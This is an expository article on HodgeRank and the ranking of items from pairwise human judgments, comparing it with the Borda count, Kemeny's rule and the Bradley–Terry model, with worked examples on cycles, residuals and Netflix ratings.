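# HodgeRank: turning pairwise human judgments into one ranking, and what happens when annotators disagree

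## Ranking from pairwise judgments before HodgeRank

HodgeRank turns many judgments of the form "this one is better than that one" into one score per item, which gives a single ranking. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2011) introduced it in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* for the kind of data that websites had begun to collect, such as film ratings and buyers' scores for sellers. The problem of combining many people's preferences into one order is much older. Mathematicians in eighteenth-century France studied it as a question about elections, and psychologists and statisticians returned to it in the twentieth century.

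An item is a thing to be ranked, such as a photograph, a film or a candidate. An annotator is a person who compares items two at a time. A label is the recorded result of one comparison, usually +1 if the annotator prefers the first item and −1 if they prefer the second.

### Why people compare two items at a time

The most direct way to learn someone's ranking is to ask for it, but this works only for short lists. Jiang and colleagues cite an estimate that most people can rank only five to nine alternatives at once, and suggest that this is probably why Amazon, Netflix and similar sites settled on five-star scales. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* likewise describes fully ranking many candidates as demanding, because voters struggle to distinguish between all of them.

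Star ratings are easier to give than pairwise judgments, but the scale is arbitrary. One viewer's four stars may be another viewer's three, and the scale can shift over time. In the ratings Netflix released for a public prize competition, the monthly average for *Shakespeare in Love* fell over the 74 months of data while the average for *Dune* rose. An average over all users therefore mixes ratings that may not be comparable. Pairwise comparisons avoid much of this problem because a person's habits with the scale affect both items in the pair. In some settings, such as tennis tournaments, comparisons are the only data available.

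Comparing every pair takes many questions. A set of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 for 20 items and 499,500 for 1,000. No annotator will judge half a million pairs, so in practice each person judges a small share of them and the analyst has to combine the answers.

### Labels, gaps and the comparison graph

Suppose a photography club wants to order four pictures for a calendar: a harbour, a cat, a snowy field and a bridge. Members look at two pictures at a time and click the one they prefer. After a week the club has 19 judgments.

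| First photo | Second photo | Labels | First preferred | Second preferred | Average label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | Cat | 10 | 7 | 3 | +0.4 |
| Cat | Snow | 5 | 3 | 2 | +0.2 |
| Cat | Bridge | 4 | 3 | 1 | +0.5 |

The comparison graph for these data has a point for each of the four photographs and a line between any two that someone has compared. It has three of the six possible lines, and all three meet at the cat photograph.

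A common score gives each item one number, chosen so that the difference between two items' scores matches the labels on that pair as closely as possible. If the bridge scores 0, the cat must score 0.5, the snow 0.3 and the harbour 0.9 to reproduce all three averages exactly. Only the differences matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The scores also cover pairs that nobody judged. For example, the harbour should beat the bridge by 0.9, since it beats the cat by 0.4 and the cat beats the bridge by 0.5. Chaining comparisons like this makes it possible to rank the items without judging every pair. It fails if the graph splits into two separate pieces, because no chain connects them.

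The club's labels are incomplete, since three pairs have none, and imbalanced, since one pair has ten labels and another has four. A simple count of clicks shows why imbalance matters. The cat won nine comparisons and the harbour seven, yet members preferred the harbour when they saw the two side by side. The cat leads the count only because it appeared in all 19 comparisons and the harbour in ten. (Individual labels can also be wrong, through inattention or through a habit of clicking the left-hand picture.)

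The Netflix dataset shows both features on a much larger scale. It holds ratings of about 17,000 films by 480,000 customers. The average customer rated 209 films, which leaves about 99% of the customer-by-film table empty, and blockbusters received far more ratings than obscure films did. But a customer who has rated 209 films has in effect compared 21,736 pairs of them, and different customers cover different pairs. Jiang and colleagues found that only 0.22% of all film pairs lacked a comparison from at least one customer. The comparison graph is therefore almost complete, though the number of customers who compared each pair varies widely. This depends on each person having rated many items. When a project pays annotators for one comparison at a time, each judgment covers only one pair, so the graph fills up slowly.

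### The Condorcet paradox

The club's scores fitted perfectly because its graph has no loop. When a graph has a loop, the average labels can contradict each other even if every annotator is consistent. The French mathematician Condorcet published this discovery in 1785.

Three voters and three items are enough to produce a cycle in the majority preferences. Suppose Ana ranks three photographs, from best to worst, as harbour, cat, snow. Ben ranks them cat, snow, harbour, and Cleo ranks them snow, harbour, cat. Each voter then labels all three pairs.

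| Annotator | Harbour against cat | Cat against snow | Snow against harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Ben | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Cleo | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | +1/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 |

By two votes to one, the group prefers the harbour to the cat, the cat to the snow and the snow to the harbour. No common score can reproduce this cycle, because score differences around a loop always add up to zero (each item's score is added once and subtracted once), and the averages in the bottom row add up to 1. If three voters order the items at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. Large real elections produce cycles much less often, since voters' preferences are not random.

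Condorcet gave an example with 60 voters, which Barnett translates in *The French Connection*. In it, 33 voters against 27 hold that A is better than B, 42 against 18 that B is better than C, and 35 against 25 that C is better than A. Condorcet resolved this cycle by discarding the proposition with the smallest majority, here "A is better than B", and reading the result from the other two, which put B first, C second and A last.

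Condorcet treated each vote as an estimate, with some probability of being correct, of which candidate would really serve the common good. He therefore saw a cycle as a sign of uncertain opinions, and his remedy was to drop the least certain majority. Jiang and colleagues write instead that cycles need not come from error or noise and may be an inherent characteristic of the data. Ana, Ben and Cleo disagree because they like different things, and none of them has made a mistake. Even one person can end up in a cycle by judging on several criteria at once. The three rows of the table could equally be a single judge's rankings by sharpness, colour and subject. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that, with three or more alternatives, no voting method can always turn individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet a short list of fairness conditions.

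### Three earlier ways to get one ranking

**The Borda count.** Jean-Charles de Borda, a naval officer and member of the same Academy, proposed that each voter rank all n candidates, giving n points to the first, n − 1 to the second, and so on down to 1 for the last. The candidate with the most points wins. The modern scale runs from n − 1 down to 0, which lowers every candidate's total by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged. Borda claimed to have presented the idea in 1770, but Barnett notes that no archival evidence for this has emerged; the reading on record took place in July 1784. Borda also showed that the points are a count of pairwise wins, because on the modern scale a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks lower. In Borda's example, 21 voters rank three candidates. A has the most first places, with eight, but wins only 16 pairwise votes,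 against 21 for B and 26 for C, so C comes first and A last.

Critics of the Borda count object that it can pass over a candidate who beats every rival head to head. Condorcet constructed a case with 81 voters in which A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, yet B wins the count by 109 points to 101 on the modern scale. The mathematician Donald Saari has defended this result, in an argument described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that 33 of the ballots form perfect cycles, like the one between Ana, Ben and Cleo, and should cancel out because they treat the three candidates symmetrically. Of the remaining 48 voters, 28 put B first and 20 put A first. The two camps still disagree about whether the cyclic part of the votes should count towards the winner.

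A more practical problem for data like the photography club's is that the Borda count needs a full ranking from every voter. Without one, a photo can rank high because it appeared often rather than because it is good, as happened with the cat. When every annotator compares every pair, HodgeRank gives the same order as the Borda count.

**Kemeny's rule.** In 1959 the American mathematician John Kemeny proposed choosing the ranking that disagrees least with the voters. A ranking's disagreement is the number of pairs it puts in the opposite order from a ballot, added up over all the ballots. For Condorcet's 60 voters, the order B, C, A has the smallest total, 76 (18 voters prefer C to B, 25 prefer A to C and 33 prefer A to B), and the other five orders have between 80 and 104. Here the rule agrees with Condorcet's own remedy. It always places first a candidate who beats all the others head to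 head, which the Borda count does not always do. Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem of Saari and Vincent Merlin that each of these two rules ranks the other's winner above the other's loser, but that the two orders can otherwise differ arbitrarily.

Kemeny's rule needs only the direction of each preference, and it can be applied even when some pairs were never compared, by counting mismatches over the pairs that were. The main obstacle is computing time. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, and 20 items have more than two quintillion. Some methods avoid trying every order, but the problem is NP-hard even with four voters. This means that nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable for every large set of items, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

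**The Bradley–Terry model.** Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952; Ernst Zermelo had worked out the same one in the 1920s for chess tournaments. Unlike the two voting rules, it is a model of chance. Each item i has a score s_i, and the probability that i beats j depends only on the difference:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring item's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. The analyst chooses the scores that make the observed results most probable. For the photography club, these scores give odds of 7 to 3 for the harbour over the cat and 3 to 1 for the cat over the bridge. Nobody has compared the harbour with the bridge, but multiplying the two odds gives 7 to 1 for the harbour, or a probability of 87.5%.

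The model can therefore handle incomplete and imbalanced data, but the comparison graph must be connected and there must be some upsets. If one group of items wins every comparison against the rest, the gap between the two groups' best-fitting scores grows without limit. The formula also imposes a stronger requirement. If the harbour is more likely than not to beat the cat, and the cat the snow, then the harbour must be more likely than not to beat the snow. The model therefore can't represent a real majority cycle, and any cycle in the data has to be treated as chance.

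### Ratings on the web around 2008

In a paper submitted in October 2008 and published online two years later, Jiang and colleagues explained why the classical voting rules did not suit the data of the time. Social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies voting, often assumed that every voter ranks every alternative, that all pairs carry equal weight, and that a comparison has only two possible outcomes. The Netflix ratings violated all three assumptions. A typical customer had seen a tiny part of the catalogue, and popular films had far more ratings than others. The ratings also showed how strongly a customer preferred one film to another. Five stars against one indicates a stronger preference than three against two, but a method that records only the winner treats them alike.

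That last objection applies to the basic Bradley–Terry model as much as to Kemeny's rule. With 17,000 films, an exact search for Kemeny's ranking was also unrealistic. The Borda count was easy enough to compute, but it was not designed for ballots with 99% of the entries missing.

Jiang and colleagues also argued that existing work on combining rankings treated the final ranking as its main and often its only goal. For example, the Borda count gives Ana, Ben and Cleo's three photographs three pairwise wins each, and the Bradley–Terry model gives them equal scores. Three photographs that everyone finds equally good would get the same result. Jiang and colleagues wanted every ranking to come with a "certificate of reliability", a measurement that would tell these two cases apart.

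## Least squares on a graph, 2008 to 2011

HodgeRank finds the common scores by least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to scattered points. The part of the labels that no set of scores can match measures how much the labels contradict each other.

### From labels to scores

Let w_ij be the number of labels on items i and j, and ȳ_ij their average, which is positive when annotators on balance prefer i. Mathematicians call such a collection of averages a flow, because each one has a size and a direction along its line of the comparison graph. This one is the mean flow. Jiang and colleagues choose the scores s that make this sum as small as possible:

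Σ w_ij (s_i − s_j − ȳ_ij)²

The sum includes only the pairs that someone has compared, so HodgeRank doesn't need estimates of the missing averages. A pair with ten labels counts ten times as much as a pair with one.

Fitting the averages gives the same scores as fitting every label separately. If y stands for a single label, the squared errors on one pair add up to

Σ (s_i − s_j − y)² = w_ij (s_i − s_j − ȳ_ij)² + Σ (y − ȳ_ij)²

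The last term measures how much annotators disagree about that pair. It does not contain the scores, so it has no effect on the fit.

When each label equals the true score difference plus independent, normally distributed noise, the least-squares scores are the ones that make the observed labels most probable. Labels from simple clicks can only be +1 or −1, so they don't fit this model, and the main reason to use least squares for them is that it is easy to compute. A 2009 version of the paper by Jiang and colleagues also studied fits that minimise absolute errors, which a few extreme labels distort less, but the published version omits that analysis.

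### The normal equations

At the minimum, the slope of the sum with respect to each score is zero. This gives one equation per item:

Σ_j w_ij (s_i − s_j) = Σ_j w_ij ȳ_ij

Together these are the normal equations, L s = b. The matrix L is the graph Laplacian. Each diagonal entry is the number of comparisons involving that item, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the number of comparisons between that pair. The entry b_i is the sum of the labels on item i's comparisons, with signs chosen so that a positive label favors i. For labels of +1 and −1, b_i is the item's wins minus its losses.

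Dividing an item's equation by its number of comparisons shows that its score equals the average score of its opponents, weighted by how often it met each one, plus its net wins per comparison. This corrects for items that appear more often or face harder opponents. In the photography club example, the cat photograph won nine comparisons and lost ten, a net of −0.05 per comparison. But it met the high-scoring harbour more often than anything else, and its opponents' average was 0.55, so its score is 0.5. The snow photograph met only the cat and lost three comparisons out of five, so its score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

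The equations depend only on the differences between scores, so they never determine the scores completely, and L has no ordinary inverse. Jiang and colleagues take the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared scores, and compute it using the Moore–Penrose inverse in place of the ordinary one. On a connected graph, this is the solution whose scores add up to zero.

If the graph splits into pieces, each piece has its own free constant. The formula still returns a number for every item, with the scores in each piece adding up to zero, but comparing scores across pieces is meaningless. If ten excellent photographs formed one piece and ten dreadful ones another, the weakest excellent photograph would get a negative score and the best dreadful one a positive score. Lin and Tsai (2018), in *An Application of HodgeRank to Online Peer Assessment*, had this problem in a calculus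 course where 133 students each graded five randomly chosen classmates per assignment. The comparison graph had 21 pieces after the first assignment and still had two after the sixth. They could rank the whole class together only from the seventh assignment onwards.

### A worked example with a cycle

Suppose annotators compare three items. A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons, B beats C in 7 of 10, and C beats A in 3 of 5. The majorities form a cycle. A has ten wins and five losses, B nine and eleven, and C six and nine, so the normal equations are:

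15 s_A − 10 s_B − 5 s_C = 5

−10 s_A + 20 s_B − 10 s_C = −2

−5 s_A − 10 s_B + 15 s_C = −3

The solution whose scores sum to zero is s_A = 0.233, s_B = −0.067 and s_C = −0.167. The residual is the mean flow minus the fitted difference.

| Pair | Labels | Mean flow | Fitted difference | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 10 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B over C | 10 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A over C | 5 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

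HodgeRank puts A above C even though most annotators who compared the two chose C. The direct evidence is an average of −0.2 from five labels. The indirect evidence, through B, suggests that A leads C by 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. A chain of two links is less precise than either link alone, so two links of ten labels each carry the same weight together as five direct labels. The fitted difference of 0.4 is therefore halfway between −0.2 and 1.0. If 25 annotators had compared A with C and split in the same proportion, 15 to 10 for C, the two items would have tied, and with more than 25, C would have ranked higher.

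The residuals form a cycle. Multiplied by the number of labels, they are 3 for A over B, 3 for B over C and 3 for C over A. At each item, the amounts for and against cancel, so the residuals favour no item overall. The normal equations guarantee this for any data. Jiang and colleagues then split the residuals into short and long cycles.

### Turning ratings into a flow

Star ratings need converting into pairwise comparisons before the fit. Jiang and colleagues list four ways to do this, each using only people who rated both items. Suppose three customers rate films i and j. The first gives them five stars and one, the second four and two, and the third three and four.

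| Conversion | Definition | Value here | What leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score difference | average of (rating of i − rating of j) | 1.67 | adding a constant to one customer's ratings |
| Log ratio | average of (log rating of i − log rating of j) | 0.67 | multiplying one customer's ratings by a constant |
| Binary | share preferring i minus share preferring j | 0.33 | any change that keeps each customer's order |
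| Log odds | log of (share rating i at least as high as j ÷ share rating j at least as high as i) | 0.69 | any change that keeps each customer's order |

The log ratio suits quantities that multiply along a chain, such as exchange rates. The binary conversion matches labels of +1 and −1. The log odds put the scores on the same scale as the Bradley–Terry model, although least squares fits the scores differently. The log odds become infinite when everyone prefers the same item in a pair.

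The choice of conversion can affect the ranking. Jiang and colleagues tried the first three conversions on six Netflix films. All three put *Shakespeare in Love*, *Witness* and *October Sky* in the top three, but each in a different order, and they agreed on the order of the bottom three. The researchers left out the log odds, which gave poor results, because nothing about star ratings suggested a logarithmic scale.

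### The computing cost

Solving the normal equations for n items takes arithmetic steps proportional to n³. For the 17,000 Netflix films, that is about five trillion steps, which a modern computer can do in minutes. When most pairs have no labels, faster methods can skip the empty entries.

Kemeny's rule also minimises a sum of squared errors, but the fitted value for each pair is the sign of s_i − s_j, +1 or −1, rather than the difference itself. When the labels are also +1 or −1, each squared error is 0 if the ranking agrees with the label and 4 if it does not, so the total is four times the number of disagreements. For the items A, B and C above, the order A, B, C disagrees with 8 of the 25 labels and every other order disagrees with at least 11, so here Kemeny's rule gives the same ranking as HodgeRank.

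Allowing only signs makes the problem hard. When score differences can vary smoothly, the best fit can be found by solving a set of linear equations, but with signs there are n! separate orders and no such method for finding the best one. The problem was known by 2001 to be NP-hard for four voters, but the case of three remained open until July 2026, when *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) settled it. The OpenAI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof, which now has a computer-checked version. The problem is therefore hard for every fixed number of voters from three upwards. With two voters it is easy, because either voter's ranking is optimal.

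### Why complete data give the Borda count

Suppose that each of m voters labels every pair of n items +1 or −1, as happens when everyone submits a full ranking. Every pair then has m labels, and the equation for item i becomes

m(n − 1) s_i − m Σ_{j≠i} s_j = m Σ_j ȳ_ij

Since the scores add up to zero, the sum of all the other scores is −s_i. The left side is therefore m n s_i, and

s_i = (1/n) Σ_j ȳ_ij

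Each score is the item's total average label divided by n. Now let W_i be the number of pairwise comparisons that item i wins over all voters, which is its Borda count. It loses the other m(n − 1) − W_i, so

s_i = 2W_i / (mn) − (n − 1)/n

The numbers of voters and items are the same for every candidate, so a higher Borda count always means a higher HodgeRank score, and the two methods rank the candidates in the same order.

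The connection between the Borda count and least squares is older than HodgeRank. According to *A geometric examination of Kemeny's rule* (Saari and Merlin, 2000), the statistician Maurice Kendall characterised the Borda count as the nearest consistent set of pairwise results in Euclidean distance. G. B. Crawford used the same row averages, on a logarithmic scale, in the 1980s. Jiang and colleagues extended the count to data with missing comparisons and unequal numbers of comparisons per pair, and used the residual to check the result.

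The best-known objection to the Borda count therefore also applies to HodgeRank. Suppose three voters rank three items in the order A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

| Item | Pairwise wins | Average labels against the other two | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | +0.2 against B, +0.2 against C | 0.133 |
| B | 7 | −0.2 against A, +1 against C | 0.267 |
| C | 2 | −0.2 against A, −1 against B | −0.4 |

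B comes first, although three of the five voters rank A first. B leads because every voter ranks it above C, while two voters rank C above A. The Bradley–Terry model also puts B first, since with balanced data its order also follows the number of wins. Kemeny's rule gives A, B, C, which disagrees with the voters on four comparisons, while B, A, C disagrees on five.

### The case for each rule

Supporters of Kemeny's rule object to the way C decides the contest between A and B. If C withdraws, the same five voters put A ahead of B by three to two. The effect can be much larger with more candidates. Saari and Merlin report that if you remove candidates one at a time and choose any order you like for each shorter list, some set of ballots will make the Borda count produce all of those orders. Under Kemeny's rule, the orders cannot vary this freely. Jiang and colleagues also cite a theorem that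 Kemeny's rule is the only one that treats all candidates alike, always elects a candidate who beats every rival head to head, and stays consistent when candidates drop out.

Supporters of the Borda count reply that C's position carries information about how strongly voters feel. The two voters who prefer B to A rank C between them, while the three who prefer A to B rank those two consecutively. The Borda count therefore gives B a two-point advantage on each of two ballots and A a one-point advantage on each of the other three, so B gains four points and A three. The economist Eric Maskin defends this reasoning in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition* (2025). Arrow's theorem includes a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the group's order of A and B to depend only on how each voter orders those two. Maskin argues that this is too strict because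 it rules out any use of the strength of preferences. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies a weaker version allowing such use, together with several other conditions that almost all voting rules meet. The argument is weaker where the list of items is arbitrary, as it often is in annotation. Adding three more photographs much like C would widen the apparent gap between B and A on two ballots without anyone feeling more strongly about A or B.

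Saari and Merlin's own objection to Kemeny's rule is about cycles. Ana, Ben and Cleo each had a consistent ranking, but their pairwise totals are the same as those of three irrational voters, two who prefer the harbour to the cat, the cat to the snow and the snow to the harbour, and one with all three preferences reversed. The totals therefore don't show whether the voters were rational. The Borda count removes the cyclic part of the totals before ranking, but that part can change the result of Kemeny's rule. Saari and Merlin conclude that Kemeny's rule partly gives up the assumption that voters are rational, and they don't think its consistency justifies this.

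They illustrate the effect with 19 voters: six rank A, B, C; three rank B, A, C; five rank B, C, A; and five rank C, A, B. A beats B by 11 to 8, B beats C by 14 to 5, and C beats A by 10 to 9. Kemeny's rule reverses the narrowest of these results and gets A, B, C. Least squares instead spreads the correction evenly over the loop. The mean flows are 3/19, 9/19 and 1/19, which add up to 13/19, so least squares subtracts a third of that, 13/57, from each. This leaves −4/57 for A over B, 14/57 for B over C and −10/57 for C over A, which gives the order B, A, C. The Borda counts, 20 for A, 22 for B and 15 for C, give the same order.

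Kemeny's rule can also react sharply to small changes. In another of Saari and Merlin's examples, 400 voters rank A, B, C, another 400 rank C, A, B, and 200 rank B, C, A. The rule produces a tie between A, B, C and C, A, B. A single voter who switches between the first two groups can therefore send C from last place to first. HodgeRank gives A 0.133, C 0 and B −0.133, and one changed ballot moves each mean flow by at most 0.002. (Two items with nearly equal scores can still swap places, but no item jumps from one end to the other.)

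Saari and Merlin proved that the Borda and Kemeny rules each rank the other's winner above the other's loser. This is the only limit on how far the two orders can differ. If the Kemeny order of three candidates is A, B, C, the Borda order can be A, B, C or A, C, B or B, A, C, and some ties are also possible. With ten candidates, Kemeny's winner could come ninth under Borda. By contrast, any other rule that awards a fixed number of points for each place on the ballot, such as counting only first places, can produce any order alongside any Kemeny order.

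The theorem shows that large differences can occur, but not how often they do. Jiang and colleagues accept that Kemeny's rule has properties the Borda count lacks, but they extend the Borda count because it suits large sets of ratings better.

### Other pairwise methods

Other methods also produce scores from pairwise comparisons. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Thomas Saaty developed for business decisions, a judge states how many times better item i is than item j, and this ratio is entered in a table as X_ij. If X_ij is 3, then X_ji is 1/3. The scores v are the table's principal eigenvector, so each v_i is proportional to Σ_j X_ij v_j. An item scores highly if it is much better than other high-scoring items. Researchers call this the principal eigenvector method or Perron rank. HodgeRank can use the logarithms of the same table, and each item's score is then the average of its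 row. A third method, the tropical eigenvector, replaces the sum in Saaty's formula with a maximum. Its scores minimise the largest single error, while HodgeRank minimises the sum of squared errors.

All three methods give the same scores for three items. Tran (2011) proved in *Pairwise ranking* that this is not true for four or more. For any two of the methods and any two orders of the items, some table of comparisons makes the first method produce the first order and the second method produce the second, so one method can reverse the other's ranking.

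Tran's proof that HodgeRank and the tropical eigenvector can rank items differently relies on data dominated by cycles. It starts with a table made up entirely of cycles, arranged so that HodgeRank gives every item the same score while the tropical eigenvector still ranks them. Tran then adds a very small set of consistent score differences that can follow any order. HodgeRank's ranking matches the new order because the cycles left every item tied, but the addition is too small to change the tropical ranking.

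Tran also gives a four-item example with no extreme entries, where every ratio lies between 0.63 and 1.57. HodgeRank and the principal eigenvector order the items 3, 4, 1, 2, and the tropical eigenvector orders them 1, 3, 2, 4. The table scores 0.071 on Saaty's consistency check, below the recommended limit of 0.1. But HodgeRank's fitted differences account for only about 13% of the squared size of the ratios' logarithms, and the rest consists of cycles. An analyst who relied on Saaty's index would have had no warning of the inconsistency visible in HodgeRank's residual.

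The methods are nevertheless closely related. Multiplying all the logarithmic comparisons by a positive number k changes their unit and raises every ratio in the table to the power k. This leaves HodgeRank's order the same but may change the principal eigenvector's order. In *HodgeRank is the limit of Perron Rank*, Tran (2012) considered the principal eigenvector's scores for all values of k, taking their k-th root to return them to the original scale. Earlier work had shown that these scores approach the tropical eigenvector as k grows. Tran proved that they approach HodgeRank as k shrinks towards zero, which simulations had suggested a year earlier.

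The proof depends on what happens to the table when k is small. If A_ij is the logarithm of X_ij, each entry becomes

e^(kA_ij) = 1 + kA_ij + terms of order k²

The table is then almost entirely ones, and the principal eigenvector of a table of ones gives every item the same score. The small term kA_ij shifts item i's score from 1 to about 1 + (k/n) Σ_j A_ij. To undo the change of scale, one takes the logarithm and divides by k, and as k goes to zero this leaves

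(1/n) Σ_j A_ij

This is the row average that HodgeRank gives on complete data, so Saaty's method and HodgeRank give almost the same scores when the ratios are all close to 1. The result covers only complete tables with equal weights. When comparisons are missing or weighted unequally, HodgeRank's scores are no longer simple row averages.

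## What the leftover cycles reveal, and the disagreement they miss

The residual's weighted amounts for and against each item cancel, so the residual consists entirely of cycles. HodgeRank uses the size and position of these cycles as a measure of how reliable its ranking is.

### Triangles and longer loops

Jiang and colleagues split the mean flow into three parts:

mean flow = score differences + triangular cycles + longer cycles

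This is the Hodge decomposition, which gave the method its name. The technical terms come from physicists, who split the motion of a fluid in much the same way. The score differences form the gradient flow, the triangular cycles form the curl flow, and the longer cycles form the harmonic flow.

The curl of three items is the sum of the mean flow around their triangle, provided annotators have compared all three pairs:

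curl(i, j, k) = ȳ_ij + ȳ_jk + ȳ_ki

Score differences add up to zero around any loop, so if the curl is not zero, no scores can match all three averages exactly. With a single label of +1 or −1 on each pair, the curl is 3 or −3 if the labels form a cycle and 1 or −1 if they fit a ranking. So even labels that fit a ranking have some curl when they record only the winner. Maurice Kendall and B. B. Smith counted cyclic triples in 1940, and the curl extends their count to averages and star ratings, where a contradiction can be large or small.

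Some contradictions don't show up in any triangle. Suppose annotators compare four photographs in a ring, ten times per pair, and A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by eight votes to two. All four photographs get the same score, so the residual is the entire mean flow of 0.6 per pair. Nobody compared A with C or B with D, so the graph has no triangle on which to measure a curl, and the residual is a harmonic flow. Perotti (2024), in *Analysis of the inference of ratings and rankings in complex networks*, draws a network of eight items that can contain both kinds of cycle, one in a triangle and the other in a loop of five items where only neighbours are compared.

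Harmonic flows make a ranking fragile. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2017), in *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation*, call them the source of "voting chaos", in which any item can win depending on which comparisons are missing. In the ring of photographs, dropping the comparison between D and A leaves a chain with A at the top, while dropping the one between A and B puts B at the top.

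Adding comparisons turns a harmonic flow into curl. If annotators also compare A with C, with an average of x, the ring splits into two triangles, with curls of 1.2 − x for A, B, C and 1.2 + x for A, C, D. These add up to 2.4 whatever x is, so the contradiction must appear as nonzero curl in at least one triangle.

The same argument shows why the harmonic part vanishes when annotators have compared every pair. Diagonals cut any loop into triangles, and each diagonal cancels because it is counted once in each direction, so the sum around the loop equals the sum of the triangles' curls. A flow with zero curl on every triangle therefore sums to zero around every loop, which means some set of scores reproduces it exactly and no harmonic part remains.

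Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with the exchange rates of seven currencies on 6 November 2007. One dollar bought 0.6869 euros, one euro bought 0.6974 pounds and one pound bought 2.0875 dollars. Multiplying the three rates gives 1.000, so their logarithms add up to zero and a trader who made all three exchanges gained nothing. Every triangle of three currencies in the table was free of curl, up to rounding. Since every pair of currencies had a rate, longer loops of exchanges could not make a profit either.

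The harmonic part can also be zero when some pairs are missing, as long as triangles fill every loop. Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem by Matthew Kahle that random graphs tend to have unfilled loops only at intermediate densities, and they expect none in the Netflix graph, which is almost complete. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) has no harmonic part because its model assigns a preference to every pair, including pairs nobody compared.

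The three parts are orthogonal, which means that their squared sizes, weighted by the number of labels, add up to the squared size of the mean flow. The cyclicity ratio is the residual's share of this total:

cyclicity ratio = Σ w_ij r_ij² / Σ w_ij ȳ_ij²

Here r_ij is the residual on a pair. The ratio runs from 0, when the scores explain the whole mean flow, to 1, when they explain none of it. For the three items A, B and C fitted earlier, it is 3.6 / 5.4, or 0.67.

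The ratio takes very little computation once the scores are available. Separating the curl from the harmonic part is much harder, because it requires solving a least-squares problem with one unknown per triangle. A thousand items can form 166 million triangles, and in the worst case the number of arithmetic steps grows as n⁹, where n is the number of items.

### The certificate of reliability

Jiang and colleagues use the size of the residual as a "certificate of reliability" for every ranking. They expect a ranking with a small residual to reflect a majority consensus, because score differences then account for most of the mean flow. If the residual is large, they conclude that the data may have no reasonable overall ranking.

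When most of the residual is curl and little is harmonic, "Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory" treats the order of closely ranked items, such as the 27th, 28th and 29th, as unreliable, but the order of widely separated items, such as the 4th, 60th and 100th, as sound. In its example, a panel of gourmets can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first.

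In this rule, "local" refers to triangles in the comparison graph, not closeness in the ranking. When annotators have compared every pair, the harmonic part is zero whatever they prefer. The items in 1st, 50th and 100th place could still form a majority cycle, and that inconsistency would all count as curl. A small harmonic part in a complete graph is therefore no evidence that distant ranks are sound. To judge that, the analyst has to check which triangles carry the curl and compare it with the gaps between scores.

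Jiang and colleagues do this with a second index, the relative curl of a pair within a triangle:

relative curl = curl(i, j, k) / (3(s_i − s_j))

Dividing the curl by three spreads it evenly over the triangle's sides. A relative curl above 1 in absolute value means the cycle's effect on this pair is larger than the fitted difference between the two items.

### The six Netflix films

Their test used six of the 25 films rated in all 74 months of the Netflix data. To limit the effect of drifting standards, they compared two films only when the same customer had rated both in the same month. They fitted three versions of the mean flow and used scores from the Movie Review Query Engine, an online directory of film reviews, as an outside reference.

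| Mean flow | Cyclicity ratio | Top three films, in order | Pairs in the opposite order to the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score difference | 0.77% | *Shakespeare in Love*, *Witness*, *October Sky* | 2 of 15 |
| Log ratio | 1.15% | *Witness*, *Shakespeare in Love*, *October Sky* | 3 of 15 |
| Binary | 0.30% | *Shakespeare in Love*, *October Sky*, *Witness* | 3 of 15 |

All three ratios are very small. Jiang and colleagues preferred the binary version because its ratio was the smallest, and they noted that it predicted the review scores better than a plain average of customers' ratings, which reversed four pairs. But the score-difference version matched the reviews more closely, despite a ratio more than twice as high. With six films, the difference is a single pair, so it proves little, but it does show that a ranking with a lower ratio need not be closer to an outside standard.

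The relative curls were more informative. Only two exceeded 1, and both were for triangles containing *Witness* and *October Sky*. The value was 3.6 when the third film was *The Waterboy* and 4.1 when it was *Interview with the Vampire*. Jiang and colleagues concluded that nobody should trust the order of these two films, *Witness* and *October Sky*, and the binary version does reverse the order given by the other two versions.

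These large values come mostly from a tiny gap in the scores. The two films are only 0.004 apart in both the binary and the score-difference versions, so a curl of about 0.05 gives a relative curl of 4. For comparison, *Shakespeare in Love* leads *The Waterboy* by 0.39 in the binary version. The index is useful here for flagging near-ties, but an analyst could have suspected this one from the scores alone.

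### Cycles produced by chance

Jiang and colleagues did not specify how small a residual must be to certify a ranking. Singh and Davidov (2026) point out in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that the certificate came without a formal procedure for using it.

A low ratio can simply mean that the comparisons could not contradict each other. The photography club's comparison graph had no loop, so its ratio would have been 0 no matter how careless the annotators were.

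A high cyclicity ratio can come from noise. With n items and every pair compared, the mean flow is a vector with n(n − 1)/2 dimensions. Scores can account for n − 1 of them, and the other (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 are cyclic. If each pair has one label, decided by a coin toss, the average cyclicity ratio is the cyclic share of the dimensions, (n − 2)/n. This is about 0.33 for three items and 0.93 for thirty. A ratio of 0.9 is therefore far above the random average for three items but close to it for thirty.

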